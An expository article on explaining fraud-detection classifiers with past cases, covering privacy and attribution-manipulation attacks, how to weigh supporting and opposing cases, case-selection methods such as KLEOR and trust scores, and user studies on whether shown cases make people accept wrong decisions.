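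A second attack tries to recover the whole training set. After each answer, it looks for inputs that none of the records found so far influences, so that the next explanation has to contain a new record. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs but only about 4% to 5% of the 2,000 records in the other two sets, because the method finds roughly as many records as a case has features, and the photographs had 2,048 features each. For data with few features, Shokri and colleagues had more success submitting each revealed record as the next query.

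These experiments used small training sets and simple models, and let the attacker ask unlimited questions. A customer who receives one explanation for one held transfer is in a much weaker position, but still sees other people's records without any attack. Shokri and colleagues write that "example-based methods are useful but cannot be considered safe".

Leake replies to the privacy argument that other explanations also have drawbacks, such as giving away a company's trade secrets. Later research supports this. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. In one, an attacker who received gradients as explanations copied an image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries, compared with 1,000 when the system returned only labels. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defence always works.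 The risk depends on which information gets out, who obtains it and what they already know.

A bank therefore first has to decide who will see the cases. Fraud analysts already work with customers' payments, so showing them a few more adds little risk. Limiting the number of queries would hinder the second attack by Shokri and colleagues, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that it would not stop someone from leaking, stealing or passing on an explanation that the system had legitimately produced.

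### Steering the choice of cases

Anyone who relies on the cases as evidence also has to trust whoever controls their selection. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri show in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) that a developer can train a model to make a chosen training case look influential. They picked 50 training images at random from each of three collections and tried, one at a time, to move each to first place in the ranking. They succeeded for 64%, 88% and 74% of the images while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. The highest success rate was 94%, for which accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

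These attacks take place during training and leave the influence calculation itself correct, so an auditor who recalculates the scores gets the same ranking. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some cases can't be moved to the top of the ranking, whatever the model. They ranked cases by influence on a whole test set, as a company might do to decide what to pay its data suppliers, and did not try to change the explanation of a single flag.

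Yadav and colleagues found an even simpler way to change the scores, by multiplying all the weights of a logistic model by the same number. This leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but can change the ranking, and a detector with one feature and a threshold of 0.5 shows why. Two training cases, both labelled fraud, have feature values of 1 and 3. For any query, each case's influence is proportional to its feature value times one minus its score.

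| Weight | Influence of the case at 1 | Influence of the case at 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | the case at 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 | the case at 3 |

Halving the weight leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so no decision changes, but the system would show a different case. In a logistic model, halving the weight would not change the case chosen by gradient cosine, because gradient cosine ignores the size of the gradients.

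People who supply the data can interfere too. Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, describe attacks by suppliers who want a larger share of the payment for training data. One attack, which exploits the tendency of unusual cases to be influential, raised the supplier's share by 185% to 643%. Fraudsters supply some of a bank's training data by committing fraud. A gang might in principle make a few unusual payments that later displace more useful cases on the analyst's screen, although the experiments used images and text, not payments. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely considered participants who manipulate the attribution scores while keeping the model useful.

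Cases chosen by plain similarity are harder for a gang to push onto many screens, because each odd payment is close to few queries. But the bank can steer them very easily by trying several distances, feature sets and thresholds, then keeping the combination whose cases make its flags look best. In the five-payment example at the beginning, switching from cosine similarity to straight-line distance removed the false alarm from the analyst's screen.

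## Should the system also show cases that count against the flag?

The rumour system of Nguyen and colleagues stores only items that the detector has flagged, so every case it can show has the same label as the new item, even if the new flag is wrong. The same happens at a bank that keeps only flagged payments and shows the labels the detector gave them.

Suppose one alert in five is real. Before the analyst looks at any cases, the held transfer has a 20% chance of being fraud. The detector flagged all five of the nearest stored payments, but the case base contains only flagged payments, so this would happen whether or not the transfer is fraud. Seeing that all five were flagged therefore leaves the chance at 20%.

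Verdicts can change it. Suppose a neighbour turns out to be a confirmed fraud with probability 0.6 if the alert is real and 0.1 if it is false. Each confirmed neighbour then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, which is 6, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If $k$ of the five neighbours are confirmed frauds,

$$\text{odds}=\frac{1}{4}\times 6^{k}\times\left(\frac{4}{9}\right)^{5-k}$$

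| Confirmed frauds among five neighbours | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

The multiplication assumes that the neighbours' verdicts are independent of one another once we know whether the alert is real. Real neighbours break this assumption because they resemble one another as well as the query. For example, one gang may be behind four of them, and one investigator may have closed all four files in an afternoon. If those four verdicts amount to a single finding, they should count once, which leaves one confirmed fraud and one false alarm and lowers the chance that the alert is real from 99% to 40%.

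The calculation also assumes that the system picks neighbours without regard to their verdicts. If so, three confirmed frauds out of three would raise the chance that the alert is real to 98%. But suppose the system searches the 20 nearest payments for three confirmed frauds and shows only those. At the same rates, it would find three almost every time if the alert is real, and about 32% of the time if it is false. The screen would look the same, but the chance that the alert is real would be only 44%.

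### Missing and mistaken verdicts

Investigators seldom check payments that raised no alert, so a bank may have to assume such a payment was genuine if months pass without a complaint. That assumption is fairly safe for stolen cards but not for money laundering, where the customer may be part of the scheme.

An analyst can also easily mistake a missing verdict for a false alarm. Suppose investigators have confirmed one neighbour as fraud and have not looked at the other four. If they skipped those four for reasons unrelated to fraud, only the confirmed one counts, and the chance that the alert is real is 60%. An analyst who reads the four blanks as false alarms would put that chance at 5.5%.

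Verdicts can also be wrong, because analysts who trust the detector may confirm its flags without much checking. If they record 30% of genuine payments as fraud, a neighbour has a "fraud" verdict with probability 0.72 when the alert is real and 0.37 when it is false. Four "fraud" verdicts out of five then raise the chance that the alert is real to 61%, rather than the 99% that accurate verdicts would give. These mistakes can spread, because an analyst who sees a wrong verdict beside a later alert may confirm that alert because of it.

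Even correct verdicts become less useful as fraud schemes change, so Weerts and colleagues suggest colouring cases by age or letting the analyst filter out old ones.

### The argument for supporting cases only

An analyst with a long queue wants a short answer to "why was this flagged?", and cases that all support the flag provide one. Poché and colleagues write that similar examples should reassure users about the model's decision, and that a similar case with a different prediction confuses them.

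*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) tested explanations that combined a past case with a short text and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In this preliminary evaluation, notes of caution appeared to damage users' confidence, but the system gave those notes when it was uncertain, which is when users should be less confident. Explanations can also reassure people when they shouldn't. In the experiments reported in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021), people who saw similar cases judged a classifier's mistakes to be more correct.

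Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, aim to find convincing cases, but they warn that an explanation that hides uncertainty is misleading and may be dangerous. They imagine a system that decides whether someone is over the drink-driving limit by a vote among three past cases, each weighted by its similarity to that person. Two of the past drinkers were over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.4, and the third was under it, with a similarity of 0.75. "Over the limit" wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Someone who sees only the two supporting cases would not know that the vote was close, or that the most similar drinker was under the limit. Cummins and Bridge suggest retrieving cases for each outcome when the vote is close.

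### Cases between the query and the boundary

A system that shows only supporting cases can still give the reader a stronger argument than the nearest neighbour provides. In 2004, Doyle and colleagues proposed choosing a case that lies between the query and the decision boundary. Suppose the system has held a transfer of €4,800 to a payee added that morning. A confirmed fraud of €9,000 to a payee added an hour earlier is weak evidence about it. A confirmed fraud of €3,500 to a payee added last week is more persuasive, because the held transfer looks more suspicious in both amount and payee age. Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, calls this an a fortiori argument, meaning that what holds for the weaker case should hold all the more for the stronger one.

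As Cummins and Bridge describe it, the method gives every case with the predicted outcome a score for each feature. If the system predicts that a drinker is over the limit, past drinkers who were over it after fewer drinks score highly, though the score falls again if they drank far less. An expert preferred the high-scoring cases to nearest neighbours eight times out of nine, and the exception was a nearest neighbour identical to the query.

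The method has also been used in a hospital to advise on children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, report that the explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. The explanations also included text and a confidence estimate, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of cases alone.

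Somebody has to design a scoring curve for every feature and outcome, which means ten curves for five features and two outcomes. Cummins and Bridge avoid this work with KLEOR (Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval), which needs only an ordinary similarity measure. It first finds the nearest miss, the closest case with the opposite outcome, and then looks for a case with the query's outcome on the way there. They give three versions of the rule:

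- Sim-Miss picks the case most similar to the nearest miss.
- Global-Sim does the same, but considers only cases that are more similar to the query than the nearest miss is.
- Attr-Sim applies that test to each feature separately. It keeps the cases that pass on the most features, then picks the one most similar to the nearest miss.

The next table applies these rules to the held transfer, whose numbers are again 0.8 for how unusual the amount is and 0.6 for how new the payee is. Payments A and D come from the first example, and F, G and H are new. A payment's similarity to the transfer is 1 minus the average difference across the two numbers.

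| Stored payment | Numbers | Verdict | Similarity to query | Similarity to D | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.5) | fraud | 0.90 | 0.65 | nearest-neighbour search |
| D | (0.4, 0.3) | genuine | 0.65 | – | – (the nearest miss) |
| F | (0.2, 0.2) | fraud | 0.50 | 0.85 | Sim-Miss |
| G | (0.7, 0.2) | fraud | 0.75 | 0.80 | Global-Sim |
| H | (0.65, 0.5) | fraud | 0.88 | 0.78 | Attr-Sim |

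F lies beyond the genuine payment D, so it provides little information about the transfer. G has a suitable amount but a much more familiar payee than either the transfer or D. Only H lies between the transfer and D on both features.

Attr-Sim doesn't guarantee this, however. For numbers, its test only requires a value closer to the query's than the nearest miss's is. The value can lie on either side of the query's, although Cummins and Bridge state that it must lie between the query's and the nearest miss's. Without H, the rule would choose A, whose amount is more unusual than the transfer's.

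The nearest miss can itself be misleading. If the system decides by a vote among several neighbours, one odd genuine payment may sit in the middle of a group of frauds, well short of the boundary. Cummins and Bridge therefore use the nearest miss over the boundary. Where $h$ is the closest case with the query's outcome, they accept a case $m$ with the opposite outcome only if

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,h)>\mathrm{sim}(m,h)$$

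so that $m$ is farther from $h$ than the query is.

They tested the rules on data from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, who had given their weight, sex, last meal, drinking time and number of drinks before a breathalyser test. Thirty staff and students each saw six pairs of explanations and chose the more convincing one in each. All three rules beat the hand-designed curves. Sim-Miss won by 27 votes to 2, Attr-Sim by 22 to 6 and Global-Sim by 21 to 6. The rules could not always find a suitable case, and Global-Sim fell back on the nearest neighbour for 41% of queries.

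Every prediction in the comparison was correct, so the experiment only shows which cases convince people when the system is right. A method that is equally convincing when the system is wrong would do harm. The experiment also left out the simplest choice, the nearest neighbour, so it can't show that these cases are more convincing than that.

Borderline cases have two further weaknesses as evidence. Cummins and Bridge point out that errors in the data tend to collect near the boundary, so a search there may pick a case with a wrong verdict. The search can also find a persuasive case even when fraud is rare. If 2% of payments of €3,500 to week-old payees are fraud, a bank with 1,000 of them on file has about 20 frauds to choose from. Any of these would look persuasive beside the held transfer, but the argument shows only that the transfer has at least a 2% chance of being fraud. Even that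 conclusion fails if fraudsters deliberately keep their payments small.

### The nearest case with the opposite outcome

A more direct way to show where the boundary lies is to display a case from the other side. Poché and colleagues call this a natural counterfactual, and trace it to an older idea, the nearest unlike neighbour. They pair it with the semi-factual, a case that differs from the query as much as possible but got the same decision. If $f(c)$ is the detector's decision on case $c$ and $d$ is distance, the definitions are

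$$\mathrm{CF}(q)=\arg\min_{c:\,f(c)\neq f(q)} d(q,c)\qquad \mathrm{SF}(q)=\arg\max_{c:\,f(c)=f(q)} d(q,c)$$

The second formula needs a further condition to be useful. Applied to payments A to E, it picks E, a payment of an ordinary amount, because E is the flagged payment least similar to the held transfer. But such a payment need not be near the boundary. KLEOR's rules are meant to add the missing condition by favoring flagged cases that lie toward the boundary.

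At a bank, a similar case with the "opposite outcome" can be either a payment that the detector let through or one that it flagged and investigators found genuine. The first kind helps to show what the detector responds to, particularly if it differs from the newly flagged payment in only one or two features, and is probably what a developer needs. The second kind is evidence that the new flag may be false, and is probably what an analyst needs. A case base of flagged payments contains none of the first kind and can supply the second only once it includes investigators' verdicts.

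Banks have vast numbers of payments that raised no alert, so almost any flagged transfer will closely resemble one of them. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence against the flag, and the differences between the two payments are more informative.

### Features that count the other way

Even a case that supports the flag can have features that don't. Nugent and Cunningham report David McSherry's warning that people may assume every feature of a displayed case favours the prediction. Cummins and Bridge give an example from the drinking data. A past drinker who was over the limit may have weighed more and drunk less than the person in question, which supports the prediction that this person is also over the limit, but may also have eaten a smaller meal, which weakens it.

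McSherry's ProCon system labels the features that support a conclusion and those that oppose it. It uses naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence. Suppose 90% of genuine payments and 30% of frauds come from the customer's usual phone. Use of that phone then cuts the odds of fraud to a third. If the held transfer and payment A both came from the customer's usual phone, an analyst might think this match is a reason for the flag, when it counts against it.

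The model learns one relationship for the whole data set, which may be wrong for a particular case. When a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money, the payment normally comes from the customer's own phone, so its use isn't evidence against fraud. Nugent and Cunningham cite this kind of interaction between features as a limitation of ProCon, and prefer to work out each feature's effect near the query.

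Labels help only if people can take them in. Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle to compare cases with 14 features. Leaving out some features would make the comparison easier, but users might suspect that the system was hiding something.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that explains a decision with a rule only if the model made the same prediction for every past case that fits the rule. Without this check, a lender might tell an applicant they were refused for having too many accounts open, even though the model accepted someone else with the same number. For one applicant, the rule combined a low external credit rating with heavy use of available credit, and the model had predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people who fitted it.

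The reader learns more about the model from this than from three hand-picked cases. But the 700 matches are the model's predictions rather than actual defaults, so they don't show that the model is right. The method also searches for a rule that has no exceptions in the stored data, and that rule may still fail for the next applicant.

### Reducing the evidence to one number

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, measure the evidence for and against a decision with a trust score. The score is the distance from the query to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the class the detector chose:

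$$\xi(q)=\frac{d(q,\ \text{nearest other class})}{d(q,\ \text{predicted class})}$$

For the held transfer, the nearest genuine payment is D, at a distance of 0.50, and the nearest fraud is A, at 0.14, so the score is about 3.5. A score below 1 would mean the transfer was closer to a genuine payment than to any fraud.

Before calculating the score, the method can remove the most isolated cases in each class, since these may be errors. It finds them by measuring the distance from each case to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. If it removed A, the nearest fraud would be B at 0.28, and the score would fall to 1.8. At a bank, this step might also remove the first few examples of a new type of fraud.

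Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the features, and a low score means it probably doesn't. The guarantee concerns whether a decision is reasonable, and a reasonable decision can still be wrong. A flag that only triggers a review can be worth raising even when the most probable class is "genuine".

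On five standard data sets with few features, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect decisions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, the score offered little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result on the hardest image data set as essentially negative.

Later methods build on this idea. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines a query's neighbours with the classifier's own output. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the score in a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of just one.

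Weerts and colleagues object that an analyst can't check a single number against what they know about fraud. A score of 3.5 is also hard for a beginner to interpret, because the scale has no upper limit. The number may help the analyst decide which alerts to review first, but they still need to see A and D to judge whether the comparison makes sense.

### Supporting and opposing cases together

AIDE, the method of Nematov and colleagues, shows training cases from both sides. It uses influence functions to estimate whether each case pushed the model towards its decision or away from it, then separates the cases by label. For a payment flagged as fraud, this gives four groups:

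| Group | Effect on the decision | Label in the training data | What the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | towards the flag | fraud | what the query has in common with known frauds |
| Support by contrast | towards the flag | genuine | how the query differs from genuine payments |
| Oppose | away from the flag | genuine | why the query might be genuine |
| Oppose by contrast | away from the flag | fraud | how the query differs from known frauds |

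AIDE keeps only cases with unusually strong influence. It then selects from each group a few cases that are influential, similar to the query and different from one another.

To test it, Nematov and colleagues planted rules with exceptions in a collection of text messages. For example, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. After checking that the classifier had learned each rule, they measured what share of the supporting examples followed it and what share of the opposing examples broke it. These are the averages over three rules:

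| Method | Supporting examples that followed the rule | Opposing examples that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Datamodels (trains many models on random parts of the data) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| TracIn | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Relative influence | 0.37 | 0.17 |

AIDE was clearly better than plain influence functions at finding supporting examples, but only slightly better at finding exceptions. Relative influence was the worst at finding exceptions because it gives less weight to training cases that the model gets badly wrong, which often include exceptions to a rule. This weighting keeps the same odd cases from appearing beside every alert, but it can also remove the best evidence against a flag.

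Opposing cases can also help diagnose an error. In one test, a classifier mistook a fish in a photograph for a dog. People appeared in all the supporting and opposing images, which suggested that the model associated people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other photographs of people with fish that the model had misclassified in the same way.

Thirty-three volunteers also rated the explanations. All agreed that contrast improved their understanding, and between 60% and 80% found the "oppose" group helpful, depending on their expertise and the type of prediction. The study had no comparison method and did not test whether the volunteers understood the model better.

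The groups AIDE shows depend on the user's goal. Someone who wants to understand a correct prediction sees only the two supporting groups, someone investigating an error sees all four, and someone with an ambiguous case sees "support" and "oppose". This suits a developer who already knows the right answer, but an analyst reviewing a held transfer doesn't know whether the flag is correct. Showing the analyst the view for correct predictions would hide the cases most likely to change their mind.

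Showing both sides can create a false balance. If the screen always shows two frauds and two genuine payments, an analyst cannot use those numbers to judge how likely the flag is to be right, just as with a case base that contains only flags. A bank could avoid the false balance by also showing how many of the 20 most similar payments, chosen without regard to outcome, received each verdict. The analyst would then know whether those payments were mostly frauds, mostly false alarms or mostly never investigated.

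## What people conclude from the cases they are shown

Showing an analyst two past frauds and a false alarm helps only if the analyst draws the right conclusion from them. Researchers have been testing what people conclude from past cases since at least 2003. Some have measured how much people like such explanations, and others how well people can then predict the system's decisions or notice its mistakes. An explanation that does well on one measure may do badly on another, because someone can find a case convincing, learn nothing from it and accept a wrong decision.

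The participants were mostly members of the public, students or people who work with machine learning. They read digits, valued houses and chose insulin doses. Unlike the four analysts who tried the Dutch bank's dashboard, none of them reviewed fraud alerts, so the results apply only partly to a bank.

### Whether people like cases

In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey showed people predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Each prediction came with a past case, a rule or no explanation, and participants judged how convincing it was. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* (2023) that participants found cases clearly more convincing than rules.

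They used the same kind of prediction to compare ways of presenting a case. Each of their 89 participants, most of whom had a scientific or technical background, looked at 12 pub visits. The system was a case-based reasoner, so its predictions really did come from past cases. It used four displays:

- the most similar past drinker alone
- the same drinker with a table of similarities and differences
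- the same drinker with the comparison written out in words
- the most similar drinker over the limit beside the most similar one under it

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. The display with an opposing case scored about 0.3 points lower than the nearest case alone on both convincingness and trust. Gates and colleagues had expected the opposing case to help, because it shows how far the nearest case applies. The table and the written comparison did not score significantly better than the nearest case alone.

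These ratings don't show that opposing cases are a bad idea. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which ones. If an opposing case made people less convinced by a wrong prediction, it helped them. The averages for each display combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether this happened. In an earlier evaluation by Doyle and colleagues, which Gates and colleagues also describe, opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when participants thought the recommendation was incorrect.

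Doyle's evaluation covered three kinds of decision, and people found cases useful in all of them. They preferred borderline cases to nearest neighbours for the bronchiolitis decisions, but not for the drink-driving or online-clinic ones. The researchers suspected this was because bronchiolitis was a more complicated problem, where people couldn't easily tell which way each feature pushed the decision.

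Cases have done worse when people rated how fair a decision was. *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how just people find automated decisions. It tested four styles of explanation, including a similar case, the story of Claire, the driver who had an accident. The others were statistics about groups of people, how much each input counted, and a change that would have altered the outcome. Dodge quotes the finding that people considered decisions less appropriate, and the process less fair, when the explanation was a similar case. The difference was most consistent when cases were compared with explanations that described a change.

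The effect appeared mainly when the same people saw several styles of explanation and could compare them. A customer whose transfer is on hold would normally get only one explanation, so the effect may be smaller in practice than the comparison suggests.

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues used the same four styles to explain predictions about reoffending, and participants again judged the case-based style the least fair. Some said it revealed little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Others objected that the matching cases were too few or their outcomes too mixed. One participant called it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom only slightly more than half had reoffended.

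That participant had a point, because if 12 of 22 people reoffended, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The low rating was a sensible response to weak evidence, and an explanation that people rated higher might just have hidden how weak the evidence was. The explanation also gave only a count and a percentage, without describing any individual, so the result may not apply to a screen that shows three actual payments.

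### Whether cases help people predict the system

*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2019) measured both what people thought of explanations and what they had learned. Participants imagined looking for a house with help from a program that classified each house's value as high or low. The analysis covered 86 participants who passed attention checks.

The program chose its cases partly by how the classifier behaved near the query. For a stored house $c$ and a query $q$, it computed

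$$b(c)=\lvert w^{\top}c-w^{\top}q\rvert\times d(c,q)$$

where $d$ is ordinary distance and $w$ holds the weights of a linear model fitted to the nearest stretch of the decision boundary. The first factor measures how differently that linear model treats the two houses. Participants saw the five most similar houses with the same predicted value and the five most similar with the other value.

Participants rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5, then predicted how the program would classify another, similar house. The last column gives the average number of correct predictions, apparently out of 10.

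| Explanation | "I understand how the prediction was made" | "I have enough information" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.43 | 8.40 |
| Importance of each feature | 3.92 | 3.76 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 4.02 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 4.10 | 8.56 |

People felt they understood the program better when shown similar houses than when given no explanation, but the gain in correct predictions was not statistically significant. Feature importance also made people feel better informed, but they predicted significantly worse with it than with no explanation.

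People with no explanation already got 8.4 right, so seeing cases could not raise scores much. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too simple. The new house resembled the one before it, so people could probably do well by repeating the program's previous answer.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, used a longer test. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had it and received advice from a fictional system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. The system followed fixed rules, such as advising a higher dose after less than six hours' sleep. One group saw no explanations, one saw the relevant rule and one saw two past situations.

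In the first experiment, 45 people worked through 18 situations in which they saw the advice along with rules, cases or no explanation. They then predicted the advice for 30 new situations, without seeing any advice or explanation, and picked which of three factors had decided it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the factor, but people who had seen cases were no better than those who had seen no explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

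There was almost no correlation (−0.007) between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice. This is a reason for caution about every result that rests on ratings alone, including those that favour showing cases.

The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from cases. With only about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The rules were also easy to guess, since people without explanations picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people need time to work out a boundary from examples, and 18 situations may have been too few.

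### Whether people follow the advice too readily

A second experiment, with 45 other people, tested the effect of explanations when the advice is sometimes wrong. The system gave correct advice in two thirds of the situations. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they knew the system made mistakes. They then made 30 decisions with its help.

People who saw past situations followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. Showing rules instead had a similar but weaker effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the share of correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is incorrect.

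Their measure counts all the advice that people followed, right or wrong, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. Suppose the cases made people 15 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad. Two thirds of the advice was good, so following it more often would add 10 points to their accuracy, while following the bad third more often would subtract 5. An experiment of this size could easily miss the net gain of 5 points. Indiscriminate agreement would therefore look like a clear rise in agreement with no clear change in accuracy.

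The past situations shown in this experiment always included an opposing case. If the system advised a lower dose on a cold day, the screen might show another cold day on which a lower dose had proved correct, and a hot day on which the system had correctly advised a normal dose. Both cases were successes, and nothing on the screen reminded participants that the system was wrong a third of the time. The equivalent at a bank would be to show a flagged payment that was fraud beside an unflagged one that was genuine. An analyst would learn where the boundary lay without ever seeing a false alarm.

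### Mistakes that look more reasonable

A group in Dublin has studied more directly how people judge mistakes when they are shown similar cases. In their first experiment, Kenny, Quinn and Keane showed people 24 handwritten digits that a neural network had classified correctly and six that it had misclassified. Some participants also saw the most similar training images, chosen by a twin system. These images made no difference to ratings of the correct answers, but people who saw them rated the wrong answers as more correct.

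Ford, Kenny and Keane followed this up in 2020 with two larger experiments, reported in *Play MNIST For Me!*, which had 165 and 184 participants. In each experiment, one group saw the three nearest training images beside each digit, while a comparison group saw three unrelated digits. Participants rated how far they agreed that the network's answer was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

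| | Nearest images shown | Unrelated images shown |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, wrong answers | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| First experiment, right answers | 4.73 | 4.67 |
| Second experiment, wrong answers | 1.40 | 1.24 |

For right answers in the second experiment, the two groups' ratings were almost identical. Only the differences for wrong answers were statistically reliable.

The effects are small. The gaps of 0.20 and 0.16 points amount to about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, and showing cases accounted for roughly 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings. Average ratings were below 2, so people still recognised that the answers were wrong. The number of mistakes they saw had a larger effect. In the first experiment, people who saw 3% errors rated wrong answers 1.23 on average, while those who saw 60% rated them 1.99, although part of that gap may reflect which digits each group saw.

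Seeing similar past cases made people more willing to excuse individual mistakes but had no reliable effect on their trust in the network as a whole. That trust depended on the network's error rate, and was highest among people who saw 3% or 4% errors and clearly lower among those who saw more.

The kind of mistake helps to explain the leniency. In each mistake, the network had confused a digit with one that looked similar, like the 6 that Kenny and Keane's network read as a 0. Seeing training zeros that look like sixes shows that the network was at least consistent, which makes the mistake easier to forgive. Some participants may have expressed this by rating it as more correct. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the group with real neighbours learned that the network had been trained on digits labelled by people.

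Nearly everyone can see that a 6 is not a 0, whatever similar images they are shown, but an analyst can't tell just by looking that a payment is genuine. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) came closer to the analyst's situation by using numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. The 96 participants were native English speakers in Britain, Ireland and the United States. Each judged both familiar digits and Kannada numerals, always with three similar training images, and 43% of the network's answers were wrong.

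On the same five-point scale, the network's wrong answers received an average rating of 2.15 for familiar digits and 3.15 for Kannada. Leaving out neutral ratings, people recognised 77% of the mistakes with familiar digits but only 43% with Kannada, so they accepted more of the Kannada mistakes than they caught. But they recognised 90% of the network's correct Kannada answers.

Yet they rated the images shown beside Kannada mistakes as fairly helpful, with an average of 3.71 out of 5. The average was 3.49 for mistakes with familiar digits, which they were far better at catching.

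This experiment shows how much expertise matters, but not whether the cases helped or harmed, because it had no comparison group without them. People might have missed just as many Kannada mistakes, or more, without the cases.

### Showing typical cases instead of the nearest ones

If non-experts miss mistakes because they don't know what a numeral should look like, a system could show them good specimens. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this idea with a method that works as follows:

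1. For each numeral, find the regions of the image that matter most to the network, first in individual images and then across the whole class.
2. Build a prototype of the numeral by taking the median brightness of each pixel across its training images.
3. When the network gives an answer, show the three training images of that numeral that differ least from the prototype in the important regions.

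If $P$ is the prototype and $M_1,\dots,M_7$ are masks that keep only the important regions, the system chooses the training images $c$ with the lowest values of

$$L(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\lVert M_i\odot(c-P)\rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

In the experiment, 98 English speakers judged 36 of the network's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw typical images and the other saw nearest neighbours chosen by a twin system.

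| Measure | Typical images | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong answers as correct (1–5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of right answers as correct (1–5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share of answers judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Share of answers misjudged | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per answer | 12.9 | 15.7 |

People who saw typical images were more sceptical of wrong answers but not of right ones, and they decided faster. Their ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction were no higher, so a questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

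To gain this advantage, the method gives up some of the similarity to the query that an explanation by similar cases is supposed to provide. The formula compares each training image with the prototype and doesn't include the query. If the system ranks all the training images of a class, as one passage in the paper states, every image the network classifies as a 4 gets the same three fours. The system may instead first narrow the choice to a list of neighbours, in which case the query has some influence. The chosen images were on average farther from the query than ordinary neighbours were (6.87 compared with 4.92).

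They therefore work much like the pictures in a field guide. A reader can see that the query doesn't look like a proper 4, but learns little about why the network classified it as one. That may be enough for an analyst who only needs to judge whether a flag is right. Prototypes would be harder to provide for fraud than for numerals, because stolen cards, fake builders and hijacked accounts share no single typical form. The bank would need a separate prototype for each scheme, and the detector would have to identify the likely scheme.

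### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

Some of the best results for nearest neighbours come from tests with photographs. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared them with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. In the study, 320 members of the public judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half saw pictures from 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and the rest saw pictures of dogs labelled by breed.

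Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score, a short definition of the label and three random pictures that fitted the label. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three training images nearest to the photograph, all from the class the classifier had chosen. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

| Additional explanation | Objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
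| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

For objects and animals, neighbours were significantly better than GradCAM. For dog breeds, they were significantly worse than no additional explanation.

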